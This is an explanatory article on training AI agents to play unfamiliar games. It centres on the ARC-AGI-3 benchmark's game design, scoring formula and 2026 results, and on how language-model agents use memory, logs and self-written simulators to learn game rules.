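The method also earned higher returns on unseen levels of the Procgen games BigFish, StarPilot and Miner. In a harder test, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on six types of Minigrid task and evaluated it on four others, where it improved from episode to episode. All ten types use the same symbols for walls, doors and keys, so this is still a modest step toward handling a new game.

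### One network trained on many games

AdA's tasks all take place in one artificial world. Another group trained a single network on many existing games, hoping that experience with some would help it play others.

DeepMind's Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (2022), was the best-known early attempt to train one agent on many tasks. It was a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, trained to imitate recordings of 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captioning, conversation and stacking blocks with a robot arm. With one set of weights, it reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of these tasks.

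This showed that one network can hold many skills, but not that learning some tasks helps with others. To test that, DeepMind kept four tasks out of Gato's training and then gave it demonstrations of them. Earlier training helped with some of the four, particularly when it had included similar tasks. It didn't help with the Atari game Boxing, where a network that started from random weights did at least as well. Gato also needed further weight updates to learn the new tasks, because its memory was too short to hold useful demonstrations.

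SIMA (2024), also from DeepMind, was more likely to transfer its skills because its games had more in common. It played commercial 3D games from the screen image, using a keyboard and mouse, and followed short instructions such as "climb the ladder". DeepMind trained versions of SIMA on all but one of the games and tested them on the one left out. On average, they did nearly as well as an agent trained only on that game. Walking, turning, opening menus and collecting things work in much the same way across these games, and each instruction gave SIMA its goal. SIMA therefore had less to discover than AdA did in a world with hidden rules.

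DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is built around the Gemini language model. It can pursue broader goals, explain what it intends to do and talk with the player. DeepMind tested it in two games held out from training, the Viking survival game ASKA and a research version of Minecraft, and found that it did better than the first SIMA in both. This is evidence of competence in unfamiliar games, but it doesn't show how much of that competence came from practice with other games, because Gemini had already learned a great deal about survival games, and Minecraft in particular, from text and images.

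SIMA 2 can also practice without human demonstrations. Gemini proposes tasks and scores the attempts, and the resulting experience helps train the next version. DeepMind tried this in worlds made by Genie 3, a model it released in August 2025 that turns a text prompt into a scene the user can move through in real time. Generating new worlds on demand would remove one of the main limits on this kind of training. But Genie 3's worlds stayed consistent for only a few minutes and allowed a limited range of actions, whereas self-play relied on an exact simulator. They also lack the clear, built-in score that self-play used, so another model has to judge whether the agent succeeded.

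The most striking successor in 2026 was the team of Gemini 4 Argon agents that finished Minecraft, though they did not need most of the keyboard and mouse skills that SIMA had to learn.

### Why progress was slow

An agent learns to adapt only to the kinds of variation that its designers put into training. XLand 2.0 can produce more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, but all are built from four shapes, three colors and a few relations such as "near" and "touching". AdA can fail when a solution lies outside the usual range, as it did with the Spacer Tool.

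Adding more tasks of the same kind has limited benefit. Bauer and colleagues trained one set of agents in 4,000 different worlds and another in a single empty room with 5,000 starting arrangements, using 50,000 games in both cases. Larger networks kept doing better in the varied worlds, but in the empty room scores began to fall once the transformer grew beyond 42 million parameters. The two sets of agents had different teachers, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

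Dennis and colleagues say that designing varied environments by hand is error-prone and takes a lot of developers' time, so they automated it. Even their method, PAIRED, only arranges pieces that people have supplied. Existing games offer richer worlds, but researchers usually can't change their rules freely. For SIMA, DeepMind also had to work with eight game studios and collect recordings of human play. Güzel and colleagues say a shortage of diverse, realistic simulators holds back reinforcement learning. They used a world model instead of building a simulator, but it needed a million recorded steps per game, and each agent then took about four days to train on one graphics card.

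Experience with one game also helps little in another unless the two have something in common. The SIMA agents could reuse their knowledge of 3D movement, while Gato's training on other Atari games gave it no advantage in Boxing. Transfer can fail even between modes of one game, as it did in Freeway. For transfer to be useful, designers therefore have to choose similar games, which narrows the range of new games the agent can handle.

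## ARC-AGI-3: how unfamiliar games are built and scored

SIMA's games had a lot in common, but ARC-AGI-3's designers wanted its games to share as little as possible, so that a player has to learn each one on the spot. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, set up its own game studio, whose developers made 135 games by hand. Of these, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and 55 are fully private. ARC Prize uses the semi-private games to test commercial models, which requires sending the games to other companies' servers, and the fully private ones for its yearly contest.

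### What the player sees

Each turn, the player sees a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, sometimes after a short animation. Nothing changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. A game can use up to seven controls: four keys that usually stand for directions, a fifth key whose effect varies, an undo key, and a click on any cell. According to ARC Prize's documentation, the player is told which controls are available but not which of the grid's cells, up to 4,096 of them, respond to a click.

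Models and human testers get the same brief prompt. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, it begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explains only how to submit a move.

The studio ruled out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely instead on "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for basic understanding that people can acquire without schooling. Players can expect objects to persist and collide, shapes to have an inside and an outside, things to fall or bounce, and some objects to pursue goals.

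Every game has at least six levels. The first level is an easy tutorial that a player may finish by accident, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The public game tu93, for instance, is a maze where the player must also deal with guards and moving patrols. Each game's name is a four-character code because a descriptive title could give away the goal.

### Making each game new

To check that two games were different enough, the studio compared programs that solve them. Suppose one 100-line program solves game A and another solves game B. If a single program can solve both in 100 lines or fewer, half their combined length, the games are probably too similar. Two levels of the same Procgen game would usually fail this check, since one program can solve both.

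The check compares ARC-AGI-3's games only with each other. The studio also tried to make games that don't resemble existing video games, but the paper doesn't describe any measure of how well it succeeded. A maze with patrols may have new details, but it would still be somewhat familiar to anyone who has played or read about video games.

The private games also use mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. ARC Prize learned the value of this from its earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which consist of static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model called the number 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. These are the correct colors for ARC puzzles, but the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or its color code. ARC Prize concluded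 that the model had probably trained on a lot of ARC data. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles to train on, so keeping the test puzzles secret is not enough if they closely resemble the public ones.

It is unclear whether the public or the semi-private games are harder. According to the paper, the public games are easier for both people and AI, but according to ARC Prize's testing policy, they are harder. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. This fits the paper's description, although a model may also do better on public games because they were in its training data.

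### Screening out lucky wins

The top two entries in a preview contest in the summer of 2025, which used three public and three hidden games, relied on trial and error. StochasticGoose, by the company Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58%. It used reinforcement learning to train a convolutional network to predict which actions would change the screen. The runner-up, which scored 6.71%, built a map of the screens it had visited. Both explored as widely as they could to find a winning sequence of actions.

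The studio uses automatic checks to exclude levels that random play can win. In one check, a program takes a million random steps and must not beat any level after the tutorial. In another, a program maps a level as a network of states linked by actions, merging routes that lead to the same state. It uses this map to estimate the chance that random play will win, which must be no more than 1 in 10,000.

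In a level with four keys where any wrong press loses the game, random play finds a six-press solution once in 4⁶ = 4,096 tries, which is more often than the limit allows. A seven-press solution would meet the limit, at once in 16,384 tries. The limit evidently doesn't apply to tutorials, because random play has a 1 in 355 chance of solving the paper's own example, the first level of the game ls20.

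### Two solvers out of ten

The studio tested 414 candidate games on members of the public in San Francisco, and about ten people tried each game. Each participant attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session. They had one attempt of at most 30 minutes at each game, but could restart a level. They earned $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they finished. The median successful attempt took 8.1 minutes.

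A game could qualify if at least two people independently finished all its levels. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard, so it does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the attempts at each public game. In total, 145 of the 342 attempts (42%) were full solutions.

| Public game | Levels | Attempts | Full solutions |
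|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| ls20 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 |

### From actions to a score

The score, called *relative human action efficiency* (RHAE), compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with a human baseline, which is the median count among the people who finished that level. If an even number of people finished, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts, so the baseline is the third-lowest count whether four or five people finished. In the games bp35 and sp80, only two people finished the last level, so the baseline is the higher of their two counts.

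If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the agent's number of actions, the level score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. For a game with n levels, of which the agent finishes the first k,

game score = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)]

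The first of the two quantities is a cap that stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently. The total score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. An agent finishes the first four in 10, 20, 20 and 40 actions and fails the fifth.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weighted score |
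|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 2.5 |

The game score is 2.5/15, or about 17%, even though the agent finished 80% of the levels. Without the squaring it would be 30%. If the agent had matched the human baseline on all four levels, it would have scored 10/15, or 67%, which is also the cap.

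To save money, ARC Prize stops a model in official tests once it has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level. An agent in this example would get at most 50 actions per level, so the lowest possible score for a finished level would be 4%.

People can also score low under these rules. In sp80, the median participant finished two of the six levels, which limits their score to (1 + 2)/21, or 14%, however few actions they took. A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore well above what a typical participant would get. It corresponds to a composite player who finishes every level at the pace of the median finisher.

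momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a forum post, calls the contrast between humans at 100% and AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", because the designers chose games that at least two people had solved and took the baseline only from those who succeeded. The criticism is fair as far as the headline comparison goes. But the same choices also make 100% a more demanding target for AI than the average person's result would be.

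### Which rules apply now

ARC Prize changed the scoring on April 14, a few weeks after the test came out, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). Until then, the baseline for each level was the second-best person's performance, and the maximum level score was 1.

The old baseline gave too much weight to luck. In at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one lucky player penalized everyone else. Under the old maximum, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. ARC Prize says the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

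The paper and the documentation still differ on the new maximum. The documentation limits the level score to 1.15, as in the formula above. The paper's equation limits the ratio h/a to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows a level score of 1.32, although the text beside the equation gives the maximum as 115%. The difference affects how much slow play an agent can make up for. In the five-level example, an agent that gets the maximum on the first four levels can take up to 11 actions on the last level and still score 100% under the documentation's rule, or up to 16 under the paper's equation.

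The paper's formulas also assume five levels per game, even though its design rules require at least six. The public games have 6 to 10 levels each and 183 in total, which matches the count in *Schema* (2026). An agent that fails only the last level loses 29% of the score in a six-level game and 18% in a ten-level game.

News reports in September 2026 described revised metrics. OpenAI had revised five of the figures it published when it launched GPT-6 Astra, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026), but the ARC-AGI-3 scoring rules did not change.

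### Scores from March to December 2026

ARC Prize now tests models under two conditions. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves, while the Provider Adapter also preserves its internal reasoning between requests. ARC Prize began reporting both with GPT-6 Astra in September, so earlier scores count as Standard scores. It runs each test once and by default gives the model no tools for running code or searching the web.

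| Date | System | Standard | Provider Adapter | Offline contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | – |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% | – |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% | – |
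| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.09% | – |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | – |
| December 4 | Tufa Labs | – | – | 72.56% |

The Standard scores for the last three months come from Faisal. ARC Prize does not state on its results page which harness it used, but its figures for Argon and GPT-6.2 match Faisal's Provider Adapter scores. The table therefore lists ARC Prize's figures for Fable 5.2 and Carbon in the Provider Adapter column.

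Models scored close to zero at launch. Finishing only the tutorial of a six-level game, at human pace, earns 1/21 of that game's score. A model that did this in six of 55 such games, and scored nothing elsewhere, would get about 0.5% overall. When scores are this low, a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, scored 0.18% in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, less than its predecessor had scored in March.

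Under the Standard harness, scores rose from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra, a factor of eight in two months. Many readers of the September results instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which, as Constantin points out, came from a different harness. In July, OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 did much better when it could retain its reasoning.

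Around the beginning of June, ARC Prize reworded the Standard harness's prompt to explicitly invite models to carry information forward, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize has not published a test that isolates the effect of the new wording, but it is unlikely to explain much of a rise from 1.5% to 81.2%.

Smaller models have not made the same progress, even when they do well on ARC Prize's static puzzles. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82%. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A static puzzle gives the solver all the evidence at the start, whereas in a game a model has to gather evidence by choosing actions and remember it over many turns.

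Some developers have reported high scores with their own harnesses. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from its usual 30% to 100% by running it inside an agent system called AVO. Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For both of their results, they used a stronger model or setting to replay any game with a score below 80% and kept the better score, so the figures are somewhat higher than a single run would give.

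ARC Prize leaves public-game scores out of its official ranking because developers can prepare for games they have seen. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human solutions. The effects of preparation can also vary widely between games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of tr87, but the model scored 0% in bp35 with or without it.

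### Astra's actions compared with people's

ARC Prize compared GPT-6 Astra's play with the human baseline, using the run with the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting. Astra took fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

The test's designers had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. Brute-force programs still do, but frontier models' results are more all-or-nothing. A model that understands how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as people do. An average such as Astra's 62.7% may therefore combine games it played well with games in which it made little progress.

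The comparison favors the model in one respect, because reasoning does not count as an action and a model can study the grid at length before it presses anything. People had a time limit and earned no bonus for using fewer actions, and pressing a key is often the quickest way for a person to learn what it does. Astra's lower action count shows that it needed less experience of each game than people did, but does not show whether it needed less thought.

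The official score hardly reflects Astra's lead over people because each level's score is capped at 1.15. Without the cap, an agent that needs half as many actions as the baseline would score 4 on a level. In a post, momom2 also objected that the test leaves little room to measure play better than a human's. Two systems that score 100% could differ greatly in how quickly they learn.

### What the runs cost

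ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort under each condition. The costs cover all 55 semi-private games at retail prices, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Provider Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
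| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Under both conditions, the run with the most reasoning cost the least, probably because a model that hasn't understood a game keeps making moves until it reaches the action limit, and each move adds to the cost. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than its best Standard result. The differences among the Provider Adapter scores are small enough to be chance, since each score comes from one run. With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which is harder to explain.

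Each of the twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize calculates that human participants cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. They also failed more often, so at the 42% success rate of the public games, a full human solution would cost about $35 including the bonus, roughly a tenth of Astra's cost.

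ARC Prize also gives a much lower human cost, 0.067 cents per game, for the energy a participant's brain uses. This is not a fair comparison with Astra's cost, because a model's retail price covers much more than electricity.

### The offline contest

The ARC Prize contest tests what a system can do with far less computing power. Entries play the hidden games without internet access, on one GPU, within nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). An entry that plays 55 games one at a time has just under ten minutes for each. Without internet access, entrants can't use models like Astra, and the hardware and time limits make even large open models awkward to use. ARC Prize provides a template for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but warns in its documentation that the model runs slowly on the contest's hardware and advises entrants to use it only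 for selected decisions.

Tufa Labs won both the 2025 preview and the 2026 contest, where it scored 72.56%. The two results are not on the same scale, because the preview used only three hidden games and took place before ARC Prize settled the final design. Still, a system running on a single GPU now gets most of the available score on games its developers have never seen.

Its score is slightly higher than the 70.3% of GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness, but that doesn't mean it plays unfamiliar games better. The two systems played different sets of private games. Entrants could also design and train their systems specifically for ARC-AGI-3, whereas the official ranking is meant for general-purpose models without special preparation.

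ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $850,000 for this part of the contest, including $700,000 for the first eligible entry to score 100%. Faisal reports that nobody has claimed the $700,000.

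## How language-model agents work out an unfamiliar game

GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as people did on ARC-AGI-3, so it can't have found solutions by trying one button after another. Its notes and the programs it wrote while playing show in fair detail how it worked out the games.

### From the first frame to the exit

The public game tu93 is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize has described the programs that Astra wrote for it. The moves below are a simplified illustration, but the problems come up in the same order as in those programs.

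The model receives the first frame as text, with one symbol for each grid cell. It has to guess which cells belong together. A large connected region might be a corridor, and a small block of another color might be the player, the exit or a decoration.

Suppose the model presses a key, and one small block moves up while a strip along the edge of the screen gets slightly shorter. The block is probably the player, and the key probably means "up". The model then presses the key again with a wall in the way. The block stays put but the strip still shrinks, so walls block movement and the strip counts key presses, not steps.

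Nobody has told the model what winning means. A block at the far end of the maze that never moves is a reasonable guess for the exit. The model can test this only by going there and seeing whether the level number goes up, because the game gives no other sign of success. Once it has a map and a destination, finding the shortest route is routine, and Astra wrote a program, `maze_solver.py`, to do it.

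A later level adds a guard. The program's route leads past the guard, and the player loses. The program's rules are now wrong, but the agent can use the point where the prediction failed as a clue to what to fix. Astra put the rules for fighting in a second program, `combat_solver.py`.

Patrols are harder because the same corridor can be safe on one turn and deadly on the next. Suppose a patrol walks back and forth along five cells, starting at cell 1, and the player must cross cell 3. The patrol is in cell 3 after 2 moves, 6 moves, 10 moves and so on. A player who can reach cell 3 in two moves should bump into a wall to use up a move, then arrive on the third. To plan this, a program must include the patrol's position and direction in the state. The patrol's cycle has eight phases, so a maze with 100 open cells has 800 states, which a computer can search almost instantly. Astra used `patrol_solver.py`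 for this and `sync_state.py` to compare predictions with what happened on the screen.

Astra wrote these programs in a harness that let it run code. In the official tests it has no tool for running code, so it has to keep its rules and plans in ordinary text. In s5i5, where the player clicks on controls to lengthen, shorten and rotate colored mechanisms, Astra developed a shorthand for these rules and plans. The note `14+=(59,11)` means that clicking the cell at (59,11) lengthens the mechanism of color 14. It wrote one plan as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. In another game, wa30, it recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

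### Learning without changing the weights

A PPO agent learns a Procgen game by updating its network's weights, over 25 million steps on the easy setting. Astra's weights don't change when it plays a game. It keeps what it has learned about tu93 in its notes, its earlier reasoning and any programs it has saved, and without these it would have to learn the game again from scratch.

Text accumulates quickly as an agent plays. Fox and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, when it had a searchable record of its play, typically needed 157 actions to finish every level of sb26 and 213 to finish every level of cd82, two of the shorter public games.

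Agents like RL² and AdA also adapt with fixed weights, but their memory consists of numbers that only the network that produced them can use. Language-model agents can record what they learn in notes and programs that other models can use. Bedi (2026) had an agent based on GPT-5.6 write manuals for the public games, then gave them to Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 96.42%. This result shows that most of what a player needs to know about these games can be written down. It is not evidence that Flash could have discovered the rules itself, since the games were no longer unfamiliar once it had the manuals.

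Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that lets a model store memories, write reusable skills and refine its own prompt as it plays. But a model that records a bad guess in memory as a fact may keep planning around it for several levels.

### What the two official harnesses preserve

On each turn, a reasoning model writes private reasoning, which may be long, and then a reply. In the original version of ARC Prize's test, the prompt told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but the private reasoning did not carry over.

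Under the Standard harness, a model keeps its replies from one turn to the next but not its reasoning, so it must put anything it will need later in the reply. For example, a model might reason for several pages, conclude that the shrinking strip is a move counter and that the exit is probably in the top right corner, and reply only "up". On the next turn, it can see that it went up but not why. ARC Prize wants to test how well models choose what to keep when they all have the same simple interface.

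The Provider Adapter harness instead uses the memory features that the model's developer has built. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. It also uses *compaction*, which replaces an overly long conversation with a summary so that the model can continue.

OpenAI had argued for these two features in July 2026, after investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning, and it also dropped the oldest messages whenever the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so that limit allowed about 42 screens at most. GPT-5.6 therefore had to work out the game afresh on every move, and in long games it also lost the record of its early moves.

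OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. GPT-5.6's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output because it no longer had to interpret the whole game before each move. In one game where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, it finished all six levels. Its overall score was still below that of the average human tester, which OpenAI estimates from the official logs at 48%.

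OpenAI published a combined result for the two settings, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. It also covered only the public games, while the official 7.8% that OpenAI set out to explain came from the semi-private ones. The Decoder overlooked this difference when it reported that GPT-5.6's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which is Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games.

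In September, ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games at maximum reasoning effort. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. Memory therefore makes a large difference on games that the developer hasn't seen. On the games that Astra solved with both setups, it also used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models read and write) with the Provider Adapter.

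With reasoning effort set to "none", the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If the setting works as its name suggests, Astra had little or no private reasoning to preserve, so most of the improvement came from keeping a better history of the game. But each figure comes from a single run, and ARC Prize has not tested the adapter's two features separately.

### Writing the game as a program

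Astra wrote programs for tu93 without being told to, while other systems make writing programs their central method. In Schema, Zeng and colleagues have the model treat a game as a physicist would treat an unknown system. They divide the work into *state grounding*, which means deciding what the objects are and which of their properties matter, and *mechanism discovery*, which means working out how those properties change after each action.

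Fox and colleagues describe a model that writes a function, `step(grid, action)`, to predict the next screen. A "backtest" tool runs the function on moves the model has already made and compares the predictions with the recorded screens. When a prediction fails, the model revises the code. When the function is good enough, the model runs a breadth-first search inside the program to find a route to the goal.

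ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the real game, so moves tried in a search inside the program don't count. Such a search can also find solutions that would be hard to reason out in words. In the game m0r0, for example, the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, and some solutions take more than 50 moves. With four keys, there are about 10³⁰ sequences of 50 moves. But if each block can stand in 200 places, there are only 40,000 combinations of positions, and the search needs to visit each one only once.

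This approach resembles MuZero's, which also planned inside a learned model. MuZero's model was a neural network trained on millions of games, whereas a language model may write a usable program after a few dozen moves. This is possible because it can already write code for walls, collisions and counters, and because the games have exact rules and no randomness, so a short program can describe them perfectly.

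Schema scored about 99% on the public games with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores include second attempts at some games, and some runs took up to 3,000 actions. When Fox and colleagues counted only the first 500 actions of each game, the score with the Claude models was 84.4%.

### A complete, searchable history

Fox and colleagues took a simpler approach, which won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize 2026, according to Faisal. They used PRO-LONG, the same harness they used for NetHack. It logs every screen and action, along with the model's short summary of its plan, and never deletes anything. A single game can produce more than 320,000 lines, far more than a model can read at once, so the model searches them with small programs. It might look up every move that changed the score, or every time a certain object disappeared.

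Keeping everything is useful because a player often doesn't know which details will matter. For example, a player may realize only on level 5 that a flicker in the corner on level 2 was a door opening. A model that has kept only a summary may have lost that detail by then.

The prompt is about 30 lines long and does not tell the model to build a simulator, but models often build one. In s5i5, Claude Fable 5 wrote a script that replayed all its recorded moves through its own simulation of the game, found where the simulation disagreed with the recorded results, and corrected a rule. Schema's backtest tool provides the same procedure.

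To find out what made the difference, Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 various combinations of tools on the 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game.

| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score |
|---|---|
| All tools, but no log | 24.0% |
| Log, reading files only | 23.1% |
| Log, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Log, reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Log and all tools, including writing and editing files | 41.2% |

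A model that could only read the log did no better than one that had every tool but no log. The benefit came from having both the log and the tools. The model's own notes added little once it had the log. When the researchers erased all its other files after every turn, its score fell by half a point with the log and by about four points without it.

The log helped most in games where the current screen leaves out much of what a player needs. In m0r0, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. In sb26 and cd82, where the screen shows nearly everything a player needs, it did well with or without a log.

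Such an agent's score varies from run to run, so a single run is an imprecise measure of its ability. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over five runs, but taking its best result in each game gives 60.1%. This variation raises scores that count the better of two attempts, as Schema's do for some games.

Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, adopted the same kind of log and reports a score of 99.95% on the public games. Its agent wrote 734 scripts, or about 29 per game.

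### AVO and the Duck

NVIDIA used AVO to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on its chips, before applying it to games. AVO explored more than 500 ideas for the kernels and produced code up to 10.5% faster than a leading hand-written version. Its main agent plans, writes code, tests it and saves what it has learned, while a supervisor watches for stalled progress and can step in. NVIDIA says it kept the same agent for ARC-AGI-3 and changed only the task-specific tools and the evaluation.

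AVO scored 100% with Claude Opus 5 on the public games. NVIDIA compares this with a 30% baseline, which matches Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games, so the 70-point difference combines the effect of AVO with any difference between the two sets of games.

Tufa Labs, which won the offline contest in December, had much less computing power. ARC Prize has described an earlier version of the lab's entry, named the Duck, which won a prize for the best open-source system at the end of June. It runs Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model small enough for the contest's hardware. The model writes and runs Python in a continuous session, where the state of the game is available as variables. It can look at the board as an image, as text or in enlarged sections. When the conversation gets too long, the Duck drops the oldest messages, as the official harness did in OpenAI's account. But its Python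 variables can outlast the messages, so dropping messages may do less harm.

The team reports that the model played worse with the team's hand-designed tools than when it improvised. The team credits its gains to better underlying models and to letting the model see images. Similarly, the third-place entry in June got its best score with its entire system for generating and choosing among several candidate moves switched off.

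### What the scores give credit for

In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation argues that a score obtained with a special harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who designed the harness. It distinguishes two problems: developers may tune a system on the games later used to test it, or they may prepare it for ARC-AGI-3 in general by training it on imitation games or supplying strategies that suit the format. People who take the test have had neither kind of help, and the foundation thinks a truly general system shouldn't need it either.

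The Duke University harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of tr87 but left it at 0% in bp35. Its designers had worked with ls20, ft09 and vc33, so both tr87 and bp35 were new to them. The foundation uses these results as its main evidence that success on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't. The results are a good reason to distrust a score from a few games, but they don't quite support the foundation's conclusion, because the harness carried over very well to one of the two unseen games.

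OpenAI objects to tests that discard a model's earlier reasoning. It trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning for the rest of the conversation, and it deploys them the same way in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. A test that discards the reasoning therefore measures a model in conditions it was neither trained for nor normally used in. The harness is part of the model's environment, so changing it can hurt the model's performance, just as changing the traffic hurt the Freeway agent's.

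The comparison with people also favors OpenAI here. Human testers remembered their thinking from one move to the next but had no Python interpreter or even a scratch pad, so the Provider Adapter is closer to the human test than either the Standard harness or a system like Schema.

François Chollet largely accepted the point about memory. According to The Decoder, he replied that developers may use general-purpose settings that are available to all their customers and were not made for ARC-AGI-3, provided they report the settings and the cost. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when each company uses different settings. ARC Prize now publishes results for both harnesses, so the remaining dispute is mostly about how much credit to give harnesses that people design for the games.

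| Games | Model | Added to the model | Score without | Score with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | Retained reasoning and compaction | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Public | GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema, with some reruns | 13.3% | 95.35% |
| Public | GPT-5.5 | Searchable log, added to a coding agent | 24.0% | 41.2% |
| Public | Claude Opus 5 | AVO | – | 100% |
| Semi-private | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Provider Adapter | 62.7% | 98.6% |
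| Fully private | Small local model | Tufa Labs' contest system | – | 72.56% |

The public results can't settle that dispute, because anyone can study those games. But the results do show that models from mid-2026 could work out the rules when they had enough memory and a way to run code. GPT-5.6 needed both, since better memory raised its score only to 38.3%, far below its score with Schema.

The semi-private result is the strongest evidence for OpenAI's view. Astra came close to a perfect score using general memory features, with no code tools and no strategies for ARC-AGI-3. But the model matters at least as much as the harness. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, a bigger difference than the Provider Adapter made.

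Tufa Labs' result is evidence against the foundation's claim that specially built systems fail on unseen games, because the developers never saw the private games. But they built the system for this contest, so its score of 72.56% doesn't show how it would do at a different kind of task, and the foundation's other concern remains unanswered. The evidence of generality is stronger for PRO-LONG and AVO, because PRO-LONG also improved play in NetHack and AVO began as a tool for optimizing code.

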